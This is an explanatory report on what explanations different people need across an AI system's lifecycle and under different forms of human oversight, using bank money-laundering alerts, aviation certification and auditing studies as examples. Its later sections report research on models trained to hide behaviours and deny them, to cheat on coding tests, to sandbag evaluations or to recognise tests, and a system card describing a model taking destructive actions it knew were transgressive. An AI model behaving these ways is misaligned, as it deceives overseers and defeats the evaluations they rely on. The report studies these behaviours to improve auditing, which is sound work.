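# Explanation needs across the AI lifecycle and under different forms of human oversight

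## What decides which explanation is needed?

Explainable AI is research and engineering that tries to make the behaviour of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. It dates from the 1970s, when programmers built "expert systems" from hand-written rules, which users could not keep track of once there were enough of them. Interest returned around 2016. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to researchers' need for tools to examine deep neural networks (models that derive their own internal rules from data), the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and manufacturers' need for explanations for safety-critical products.

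An *explanation* is information that lets a particular person understand why a system behaves, or behaved, as it does. Which explanation is needed depends largely on who that person is. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car, supervised by a driver, that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, but must know it in time to brake. An engineer who reconstructs the crash afterwards needs a detailed record of the car's decision-making. Neither explanation would help the other person, because the driver has no time to read the record and a warning light doesn't give the engineer enough information to debug the car.

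So one failure in one car creates two different *explanation needs*. An explanation need is what a person must understand about a system to do a given task in the time available. Several groups have listed what shapes these needs. Beaudouin and colleagues name the audience, the operational setting, the harm the system could cause and the legal framework. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists the domain, the impact on the individual, the data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion document from the French financial supervisor, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) distinguish four levels of explanation (observation, justification, approximation and replication) and choose among them by audience and business risk.

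These lists all include audience and stakes as factors. They are less useful for deciding what to show on a screen, because they cover little of what the person using it can do. A tester can send a model back to its developers, a clerk can refuse a single output, and an investigator looking into a past event can no longer refuse any. The explanation needed therefore also depends largely on the system's lifecycle stage and the kind of control the person has over it.

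### Global, local and post-hoc explanations

A *global explanation* covers how a system works as a whole, including its limits and typical errors. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), legal scholar Winston Maxwell and computer scientist Bruno Dumas compare it to the leaflet that lists a medicine's active molecules, doses and side effects. A *local explanation* gives the reasons the system produced one particular output, such as a risk score or a refused loan. Beaudouin and colleagues adopt a test under which a local explanation is useful if it shows which factors mattered most, whether changing one factor would have changed the result, or why two similar cases came out differently.

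People often need global and local explanations together. A loan officer who knows that a model tends to underrate self-employed applicants (a global fact) will be more suspicious of the reasons given for one such applicant's low score (a local explanation).

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a *justification*, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision without assuming that the system relied on them. Both count as explanations once somebody has put them in a form people can understand. Suppose a model flags a bank transfer because of its size, but the screen reports that the money went to a country new to the customer. The report may be true and a fair ground for suspicion, but it lacks what is usually called *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what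 actually produced the output. A tester looking for faults needs a faithful explanation. For an end user who wants to change a result, the specification accepts that an explanation may favour causes the user can understand and control over fidelity to the system's inner workings.

A *post-hoc method* explains a model that has already been trained. One widely used method, LIME, can explain a single customer's risk score. It makes many altered copies of the customer's record, runs each copy through the model and notes how the score changes. It then fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of a few features, to these scores. It picks the formula with the smallest total of two penalties, one for disagreeing with the model on records close to the customer's and one for using many features. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Kernel SHAP works in the same framework and ties each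 feature's weight to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Both methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, and Beaudouin and colleagues warn that the explanations are not guaranteed to match what the model really does.

A "post-hoc" explanation comes from a technique applied after a model is trained, and it may arrive before, during or after a decision. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a design for spotting suspicious payments in which each alert reaches the analyst with a SHAP explanation attached, so the analyst has the post-hoc explanation before deciding. Conversely, an auditor can reread a short decision tree a year after the event without a post-hoc method, because the tree itself is readable.

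The literature uses "post hoc" inconsistently. Beaudouin and colleagues (2020) write that local explainability is "also known as" post hoc explainability, while ISO/IEC list both local and global post-hoc methods. The 2023 CERRE report, which shares an author (Maxwell) with the 2020 paper, describes post-hoc techniques that explain how a model works overall. Anyone who finds "post-hoc explanation" in a contract or policy should therefore ask which sense its drafters meant. When to deliver an explanation is a separate choice, and aviation's regulator has written rules on it.

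### The stages of a system's life

A system goes through design, testing, release, operation, investigation and retirement. During design, developers decide what the system is for and what it must be able to explain later. In testing, they and independent evaluators look for errors and try to establish the *operating limits*, the range of inputs and conditions for which they have shown that the system performs. At release, the system passes from its *provider*, the body that develops it and puts it on the market, to its *deployer*, the body that uses it under its own authority. The deployer was usually absent from the testing, so at this stage it mainly needs a global explanation. Once the system is in operation, people ask more questions about single outputs. Investigation begins when something has gone wrong or somebody objects. At retirement, the remaining need is mostly for records, since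 a customer may contest in March a decision by a model that the bank switched off in January.

The order of the stages is loose, since investigators often work while the system keeps running, and a retrained model goes back to testing. The ISO/IEC specification divides the cycle differently, with separate headings for operation and monitoring, for continuous validation, and for re-evaluation, but none for investigation. Investigation merits its own stage because the investigator has more time than anyone involved in operation and cannot change the output in question.

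### A gate or a switch

Engineers and lawyers usually describe human control by position, with a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". These phrases have an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons, and they have become vague. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. It proposes a causal test instead. A person is a gate if the process would not produce its output without their action, and a switch if it would but they could have stopped or changed the output.

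For a human H and a decision process P, their definitions come to this:

- H is *in the loop* with respect to P if and only if, and because, P cannot produce an effective output without H's contribution.
- H is *on the loop* with respect to P if and only if, and because, P produces an effective output whenever nobody outside it intervenes, and H could intervene so as to prevent, modify or override that output or P itself.

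The word "effective" matters because a model can produce a recommendation on its own without that recommendation taking effect. If nothing happens until a clerk signs it, the clerk is a gate, even if signing is routine. If the recommendation takes effect automatically unless the clerk vetoes it within sixty seconds, the clerk is a switch. Baum and Laux observe that a well-known scale of automation levels places these two arrangements next to each other, as though one merely involved a little more automation than the other.

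The form of oversight greatly affects which explanation a person needs. Someone who must approve each output before it takes effect needs reasons for that output. Someone who monitors outputs and can intervene has to notice that a case deserves attention before reasons for it are useful, and any case they miss takes effect. Detailed local explanations may therefore serve the approver well but barely help the monitor.

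On-the-loop control has three temporal modes, including synchronous and asynchronous control. In *synchronous* control, a person watches the system live and can intervene before an output takes effect. In *asynchronous* control, a person reviews logs or samples at intervals, and corrections affect only the system's future behaviour. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a case of asynchronous control for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised chats between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, at least five conversations a week, and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer fed that feedback into the model only once, and the tutors remained unsure throughout whether their work made any difference. The sample is small, but the tutors' doubt suggests that people who correct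 a system after the event need to learn what their corrections changed, a need that the usual lists leave out.

In the *anticipatory* mode, a person sets limits on what the system may do before it acts, and revises them with experience. Baum and Laux give three features that distinguish this from ordinary design, which it resembles. The limits apply to a process already in service, they fit one particular place of use, and the person can revisit them. The person asks whether the permitted decisions are the right ones, rather than whether a given decision was acceptable, so a global explanation matters far more than a local one.

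The categories are not always clearly separate. Baum and Laux class a batch review before decisions go out as synchronous control with a delay, because the reviewer can still change the output. That seems right if the decisions go out automatically when the delay ends. If they go out only after the reviewer approves the batch, the reviewer is a gate by the first definition.

The paper's best example gives the driver of one car several oversight roles. The driver must confirm each lane change, and so is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so for routing the driver is synchronously on the loop. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but if the driver can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, that is anticipatory control. Each role calls for a different explanation. For a lane change, the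 driver wants to know whether the car has detected the van in the mirror. For a new route, there is time to read a line such as "accident ahead, saves ten minutes", and that is enough. For braking, an explanation in the moment is pointless, but it helps to know in advance how a more sensitive setting trades false alarms against late stops.

Baum and Laux add a second dimension, the source of the person's judgement. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file could reach the same view without the score, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay depends on the overlay for their judgement. Either person may be a gate or a switch. Effective oversight presupposes some judgement independent of the system, and an explanation generated from the model is not independent of it, so a person whose only evidence is that explanation has little to check it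 against.

Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for a form of on-the-loop control in which the person is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce risk substantially. On their account, a clerk who approves everything by reflex is in the loop but does not exercise oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote, defines oversight more broadly, as deliberate activity to mitigate the risks of an AI system in use. It divides oversight into a real-time layer, a systemic layer for monitoring aggregate behaviour, and a compliance layer. Its example of the real-time layer is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. That radiologist would be a gate if the report could not be released without their signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the spatial scheme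 and adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. By the causal test, that role combines anticipatory and asynchronous control.

From here on, this report uses "human oversight" in the broad sense, which includes gates as well as switches. *After-the-fact review* means that an auditor, an investigator or an affected person examines outputs or events after they have taken effect.

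### Four situations

The causal test establishes what a person can do, but not how much time they have or what the explanation is for. Maxwell and Dumas address time and purpose by distinguishing four operational situations.

During design and testing, data scientists and other experts need explanations to find faults and improve the model, and they are under little time pressure. An in-the-loop operator evaluates each output before acting on it, as when a facial recognition system reports a match, and has very little time to accept or reject the result. An on-the-loop operator watches a dashboard and decides whether the system is running properly or needs to be stopped. Maxwell and Dumas compare this operator to a pilot whose automatic system signals that something is wrong. This operator also has very little time, so the dashboard should show only critical information. During a later challenge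 or investigation, an affected person, regulator, auditor or data scientist wants to know what happened, in order to contest a decision or improve the system. Time constraints are looser at this stage.

Behind the four situations stand five purposes, which Maxwell and Dumas extract from European statutes and court rulings:

- contestability, so that people can challenge decisions about them;
- empowerment, which includes evening out gaps in information between a platform and its users;
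- control over the system's performance;
- evaluation of individual results;
- transparency of public administration.

They also name four audiences: data science teams, the human operator, the persons affected, and the regulator, judge or auditor. They then set purposes against audiences in a grid and fill it in for a social media site's detector of terrorist content. The operator needs local explanations to evaluate single alerts, and both global and local ones to monitor performance. The person whose post was removed needs a global explanation to understand the rules, and both kinds to contest the removal. If the police run a similar detector, explanations must also make public administration transparent to citizens and judges. The grid shows who needs which kind of explanation, but they leave the content of the explanations to trials with real users.

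Maxwell and Dumas call the four-way scheme an oversimplification that is useful for spotting possible constraints. Its biggest simplification concerns time. They assume that the person in the loop has very little of it, which fits a border officer looking at a face match, but a judge who consults a risk score before sentencing is also a gate and may have days. The statistics tutors were on the loop and read their logs at leisure. Some causal roles don't fit the scheme either. Somebody who adjusts the limits of a live system fits neither the design and testing situation nor the dashboard one. The last situation also lumps together a citizen with a letter of refusal and a regulator who may be able to demand the source code. It is safer to establish the role and the deadline separately, and then check who is asking for the explanation.

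### One alert model at a bank

Banks must look for signs of money laundering and report what they find to the authorities. Most still begin with fixed rules that raise an alert when a payment crosses a threshold. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, cite an estimate that 95 to 98 per cent of these alerts are false. A machine learning model can score the alerts to highlight those more likely to be genuine. An analyst then decides whether each alert has a benign explanation, needs deeper investigation or should be reported to the authorities as suspicious (*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, 2026).

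In an invented example, a bank's model passes 200 alerts a day to four analysts who each work seven hours. Their combined 28 hours allow 8.4 minutes per alert. If the estimate of false alerts holds there, four to ten of the 200 alerts are worth pursuing. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* assumes, also hypothetically, twenty minutes per alert. At that pace, the bank would need ten analysts.

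Before release, a validation team asks whether the model flags laundering for sound reasons, and where it fails. The team can answer part of this with error rates for each type of customer and payment, and with a ranking of the features that drive scores overall. It will also want local explanations for a sample of the mistakes. It might find that the model relies heavily on the age of an account and so keeps flagging students who have just arrived in the country. With six weeks to work in, the team can investigate such a finding and send the model back.

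The analyst is a gate, since the bank sends no report until an analyst has decided. Maxwell and Dumas give this same example, in which a bank officer must understand why the system rated a transaction or customer as high-risk before sending a report to the police. Reading the explanation can take only a small part of the 8.4 minutes, because the analyst must also open the account, check the claims and write down a reason. The Rwandan design suggests what might fit. Its alerts carry the three features that contributed most to the score, the account's departure from its own behaviour over the previous thirty days, and a note on whether two other detectors also flagged the account as unusual. The same text can go straight into the report to the authorities, which saves minutes. Dupont and colleagues point out that staff may feel more responsible when they contradict an algorithm than when they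 confirm it, so an explanation that lists only grounds for suspicion makes it even harder to close an alert.

Now suppose the bank lets the model close the lowest-scoring fifth of alerts by itself, with each closure final after thirty minutes (both figures are invented). Analysts are left with 160 alerts and 10.5 minutes for each. A shift supervisor watches the closures and can suspend them, which makes the supervisor a switch. One morning the share of closed alerts jumps from a fifth to a half. The supervisor needs to see that the share has jumped, that the payment feed has left the destination country blank since eight o'clock, and that nobody tested the model on such records. These facts are enough to stop the closures, and reasons for individual scores would not add much. The compliance officer who chose the threshold holds anticipatory control, and needs to know how many true cases each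 possible threshold would let through.

Half a year later, an internal auditor asks why the bank closed an alert on an account that belonged to money launderers. The answer depends on what the bank stored: the model version, the data it received, the score, the explanation the analyst saw and the reason the analyst gave. A customer whose account the bank froze has a similar question but may get a less detailed answer because, as Maxwell and Dumas warn, too much detail about how a system works helps people evade it.

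| Person and situation | What the person asks | What answers it | Time (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator, design and testing | Does the model flag the right accounts for sound reasons, and where does it fail? | Error rates by customer type, main features overall, local explanations of sampled mistakes | Six weeks |
| Analyst, in the loop | Why this account, and do I close, escalate or report? | Top three features, change from the account's own past, agreement of other detectors, known weak spots | 8.4 minutes, including the analyst's own checks |
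| Supervisor, on the loop | Is the model still working as it should, or do I stop it? | Change in the closure rate, the input that changed, whether it lies outside the operating limits | Under 30 minutes |
| Auditor or customer, later challenge | What happened in this case, and was it right? | Stored inputs, model version, score, the explanation shown, the analyst's reason; less detail for the customer | Weeks |

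Real banks divide the work in much the same way. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports interviews in which one bank treated its money-laundering investigators as the main audience for explanations and served everyone else through technical documentation and internal processes. Its analysts did not generally judge the quality of the model's output, because separate quality assurance staff did that. The supervisory authority had not defined what counts as a sufficient explanation and assessed explanations case by case.

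The supervisor's row also has a real-world example. Gerlings and Constantiou spent two years with a European bank that tried one scoring model in two set-ups. In one, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about a fifth, and a dedicated team evaluated the closures. In the other, the model closed no alerts, and planners and investigators used its scores to take the riskiest ones first. From 23 interviews, the researchers concluded that the need for explanation depends on who is liable for the outcome, and that liability shifts when the bank changes set-ups. They studied only one bank, partly from the inside, so the finding may not apply to every institution. It does fit the causal test, because an investigator who closes an alert has to be able to defend that decision. When the model closes the alert, the investigator never sees it, and somebody else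 in the bank has to answer for it.

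## What do developers, testers and certifiers need explained before release?

Before a bank's analysts see any alerts, someone has to decide that the model is fit to produce them. The people who prepare that decision have time and expertise, so they can use long, technical explanations, most of which are global. They have to establish whether the model has learned the right thing, where it fails, whether it does anything unintended, and whether the evidence is good enough to justify release.

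A model can score well in tests without having learned the right thing. *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) retells the case of a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did have a lower risk, but only because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. Error rates would not have exposed the fault, since test records from the same hospitals contain the same pattern. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the score would probably have noticed the fault at once.

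### What practitioners ask for

In 2019, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of one large technology and consulting company. All had worked on software that analyses text and had explained such software to somebody else. They described explanation needs that change as a project progresses.

Developers want to see a model's inner workings while they build it. Researchers at the company used visual tools to find unwanted associations, such as linking "he" with doctors and "she" with nurses. One described tracing such an effect to a single component of a language model, which he could remove before retraining. When the company shows clients a proof of concept, they ask about the data. Medical experts asked which public records a model had been trained on, to judge whether it would suit their own records. The researcher who worked with them started with diagrams and equations, but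 after a few weeks he showed only examples. Once a model is in use, people mostly want an explanation when an output surprises them, so they can tell whether it is a mistake or a defensible difference of judgement.

An explanation that works for developers often fails the people who read it next. One product manager gave business users a chart of percentages from LIME, a method that fits a simple formula around a single prediction. The users found the chart confusing because the percentages did not add up to the model's stated confidence, and they asked for a text summary. The researchers interviewed no clients or end users, so their account of what those groups want comes second-hand from the people who build and sell the systems.

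Manufacturing has similar problems. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) draws on 36 interviews with staff of Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Data scientists were the largest group. The paper compares the interviews with the academic literature at each stage of the life cycle and finds that most explanation methods serve data scientists evaluating a trained model. Methods for checking training data exist, but few of the practitioners used them. The data scientists felt they had little support for choosing a model's architecture or settings.

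Even at the evaluation stage, the methods often did not help data scientists decide whether a model was ready for deployment, although they did help them see whether it had captured meaningful relationships. Readiness depends heavily on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, which is hard to infer from explanations of its behaviour on familiar inputs. Many of the data scientists disliked taking responsibility for their models for this reason. Safety engineering adds another difficulty, because safety arguments usually rely on causes, while a model learns correlations. The interviewees who discussed safety considered explanation methods useful for finding errors, but did not think these methods alone could establish a safety claim.

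The interviewees also disagreed about what a certifier needs. Some wanted certification bodies to test a model on hidden data and ignore how it works. Others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models in depth. The pneumonia case supports the second view, because the faulty model would have passed a test on hidden records from the same hospitals. A test on hidden records from a hospital that treated asthmatics differently might have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to suspect a problem with asthma to choose such a hospital.

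Language models have widened the range of people who need explanations. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 71 people at ten private organisations, including lawyers, product managers and designers as well as developers. Of those interviewed, 53 per cent mentioned the design decisions behind a model, and 47 per cent the reasoning that leads to an output. Only 22 per cent mentioned the model's limits, 18 per cent the decisions behind its evaluation, and 2 per cent a confidence value for each output.

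These percentages count what people brought up in conversation, so an item with a low percentage may still be useful. Deployers, for example, can hardly do without information about the limits. Some deployers admitted that they did not know what harms an AI system might cause and so could not ask about them. Balayn and colleagues present these results as early and warn against basing legal duties on what people say they need.

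The study's most useful finding is that testers also need to know how a model will be used. Companies now often build on a model that another firm trained and that they can access only through an online interface. The quality assessors in the study wanted to know who the customers and end users were, because they could not properly test for social biases otherwise, but they had no way to find out from their place in the supply chain. Explaining the model to testers is of limited use without this information.

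### The aviation regulator's procedure

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has turned this variety of needs into a procedure. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. There EASA sets three objectives for the applicant, the company that seeks approval for a system:

- EXP-01: identify everyone other than the end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise.
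- EXP-02: characterise what each of these people or groups needs explained to support development and assurance.
- EXP-03: identify and document the methods that meet those needs, for the model, for its outputs, or for both.

The people who need explanations include at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. The applicant must also build in a way to record what investigators will need later.

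Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway. Its engineers can explain the model as a whole by looking for the images that most strongly activate one part of the network. If that part should respond to runway markings but the images are full of hangars, they have found a problem. They can explain a single output with a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the result, and check whether those pixels lie on the runway. EASA gives both techniques as examples for image networks and expects the list to change as research advances.

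EASA's concept paper calls explainability impractical unless the applicant has first built confidence in the system's performance through documented checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Explanation therefore does not replace testing. The applicant must also revisit the explanations after certain changes to the system. If an approved model moves to another airport, the lists of people and their needs can stand, but the applicant needs to review the methods. If a model that detects aircraft is to be used to detect drones, the applicant must meet all three objectives again. Moving the model to new hardware does not require revisiting any of them.

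The best thing about this procedure is that EASA makes the applicant begin with who needs an explanation and what they need explained. A team that begins with a favourite method will tend to explain whatever that method can show. The weak point is EXP-03, which requires the applicant to name methods that satisfy each need. The concept paper contains no test of whether a saliency map, for example, helps a certifier rule out unintended behaviour. The paper is also guidance and not yet law. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and according to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules.

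### Can an explanation reveal a fault nobody suspects?

Researchers have tested the tools by building faults into models and checking whether anyone finds them. An early and influential experiment was about *spurious correlations*, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. The engineer does not know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

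To create such models, the researchers added a signal to every training image of one class. In one version they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In others they used a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then measured how far each finished model *f* relied on the signal *c* that went with class *j*:

spurious score = P( *f*(*x* with *c* added) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

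The score is the chance that adding the signal to an image that lacked it switches the model's answer to the associated class. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1. Because they knew which models were faulty, they could compare explanations of faulty models with explanations of normal ones.

They tried three types of post-hoc methods. Feature attribution marks the parts of an image that mattered to the prediction, concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. When the researchers knew the signal and could see it in the image, feature attribution and concept activation could detect it. Both did worse on the blur. When they assumed the user did not know the signal and had only ordinary images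 to inspect, no method could conclusively distinguish a faulty model from a normal one. Feature attribution methods also wrongly flagged normal models.

The researchers then gave the task to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each participant saw a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend it for use. Some participants learned in advance which spurious signals might be present. Concept activation was the only method that helped them, and only with signals they could see. No method was effective for the other participants.

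This failure occurs because an explanation of an X-ray without a tag cannot show that the model relies on tags. The engineer has to choose an image with a tag, and will do that only if they already suspect tags. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanation methods when the signal is unknown, and concludes that some of them may detect it after all. Both studies date from a period of smaller image models and fixed explanation techniques, but the problem remains, because most explanation methods are still better at checking for a suspected signal than at revealing one that nobody suspected.

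Testers also have to choose between explanation methods. Decker and colleagues cite research in which different methods gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction, with no agreed measure of which was more faithful.

### Audits with planted flaws

By 2026 an AI model could do the exploring itself. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict death or disability. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in every copy. Some copies underestimated the risk of a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some jumped abruptly in predicted risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular age. The underestimation was large enough to turn a predicted risk of 50 per cent into 27 per cent.

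The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send invented patients to a model and read the predictions, but had no access to the model's internals. It audited each of the 32 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversal. In all but one of the successful runs, the auditor put the planted flaw first in its list of problems.

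The rest of the list was much less reliable. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check by program, 60 per cent failed. Most of these described something that was present in the model but too small to count, typically a step that would move a risk of 50 per cent to about 54. Another 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the program could not find. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, and the problem it listed first passed the check in only six of those. A tester who receives such a list does not know whether the top entry is a serious fault or the largest of many trivial ones. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program test each one before a person reads it.

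The same experiment shows how long a faithful global explanation can get. The auditor wrote a formula to imitate each model, and these formulas reproduced on average 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9 per cent for a human analyst's formulas. The auditor's median formula had 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. An expert with time can test a formula that long, but nobody can read it at a glance.

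A formula could also describe the model faithfully and still be false of patients. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws. Of these, 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of relationships between random pairs of variables. A developer who looks for medical discoveries in a model will mostly find noise, and may also find another misleading pattern like the asthma effect.

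The auditor had a considerable advantage over the engineer with the X-rays because its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, although they didn't mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang, who knew what they had planted, wrote a short program that found all 24 flaws. The auditor's result therefore supports using AI auditors to find familiar types of fault, but doesn't show how well they would find faults nobody has described.

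Experiments on language models come closer to that situation. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the way its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it. People who have seen the answer cannot play again, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models to resist admitting the behaviour when asked.

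The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The tools differed widely:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
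| Summaries from an automated testing program with its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

*Interpretability* tools, which read or alter a network's internal activity, helped mainly with the easier models. On models that had learned their habit from written descriptions and were less strongly trained not to confess it, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools of all kinds than with ordinary conversation.

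Two individual cases show why. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when somebody mentioned specific legislation. The investigator discovered this once in 16 attempts through conversation alone, and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into patterns a person can label. Some of the labels were about regulation, which led the investigator to ask the right questions. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The tool gave a strong clue by showing patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

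Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can find the right evidence without the investigator reaching the right conclusion. As in the X-ray problem, somebody still has to think of the hypothesis that the evidence would support. A stronger investigator would probably do better, and newer models have long overtaken Haiku 4.5. However, the researchers deliberately trained in each habit separately, which may make it easier to find than one that develops gradually in ordinary training.

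Finding a fault is harder still when the model performs worse in tests than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had one team train a set of models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team try to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. The harmless models had odd habits, added to cause false alarms. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity looked more promising than conversation, but the odd habits misled them too, and the team found their results hard to interpret and trust.

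Further training worked better than any attempt to explain the models. Training on one correct worked answer to a test question restored the full ability of every model that had held back. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging. Developers can sometimes fix this fault without knowing whether it was there. That may be enough to measure what a model can do before release, but it does not tell a certifier how the model came to behave as it did.

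### From evidence to a release decision

After testing, the developer has to decide whether to release the system. Safety engineers in many industries justify this kind of decision with a *safety case*, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. A safety case may contain a global explanation, but it also has to connect that explanation to a claim about harm. AI companies also publish *system cards*, long reports on the tests they have run on a model. Safety cases and system cards are separate from the technical documentation that the law may require of a provider.

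In April 2026, Anthropic published documents of both kinds on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. It begins with how the model could cause harm, explains how the company assessed those risks, and then presents evidence from earlier models, from the monitoring of training and from tests of relevant abilities, such as keeping secrets. The accompanying system card covers the model's capabilities, its cybersecurity skills and its *alignment*, roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend.

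Interpretability can help testers check whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. If it does, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Testers can look for remarks such as "this is a test" in what the model writes, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports that Anthropic therefore searched the model's internal activity for signs of unspoken recognition, then suppressed them to see whether the behaviour changed.

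In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Behavioural tests alone would have revealed the actions. The internal evidence makes it less likely that the model acts out of ignorance, so clearer instructions about what is forbidden may not fix the problem.

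The effect of such findings is much less clear. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, for general use in June 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic based its statement about alignment on an automated test of behaviour, which showed a low level of misaligned actions, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic made a separate case for each area of risk. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. On the risk from automated AI research, it cited tests by the outside evaluator METR, whose results agreed with its own assessment. It is hard to identify a release that an interpretability finding alone has stopped or altered. So far, interpretability has mostly helped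 testers judge how far they can trust their other tests.

Readers of this evidence also need to know exactly what the testers examined. Three days after publishing the risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) corrected a passage about simulated attacks on its system for monitoring training, to make clear that the attacks had targeted only one key component of that system. An outsider relying on the first version could easily have credited the monitoring with more than the tests had shown.

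The model that the provider tested can also differ from the product that people use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) compares models inside the same scaffold, the software and instructions that surround a model. The scaffold raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged. The paper proposes reporting the exact configuration behind each result and stating which claims about deployment the result supports. If a bank buys a model and adds its own instructions and payment data, the provider may never have tested the resulting configuration. The provider should tell the bank this at handover, because the bank's staff cannot tell from the model's outputs.

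## What does a person need when each output waits for their approval?

Once a bank starts using its alert model, its analysts must work with any faults the testers missed. They have to accept, reject or correct each output, usually within minutes. A radiologist reading a scan that a model has already marked is in the same position, and so is a caseworker reviewing a recommended decision on a benefit claim. They all mainly need to know whether each output is right.

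A short, local explanation suits a person who must approve each output, but it must also look different to them when the output is wrong. If the explanation seems equally sensible whether the output is right or wrong, reading it carefully will not help them catch more errors than skipping it.

### When review improves the result

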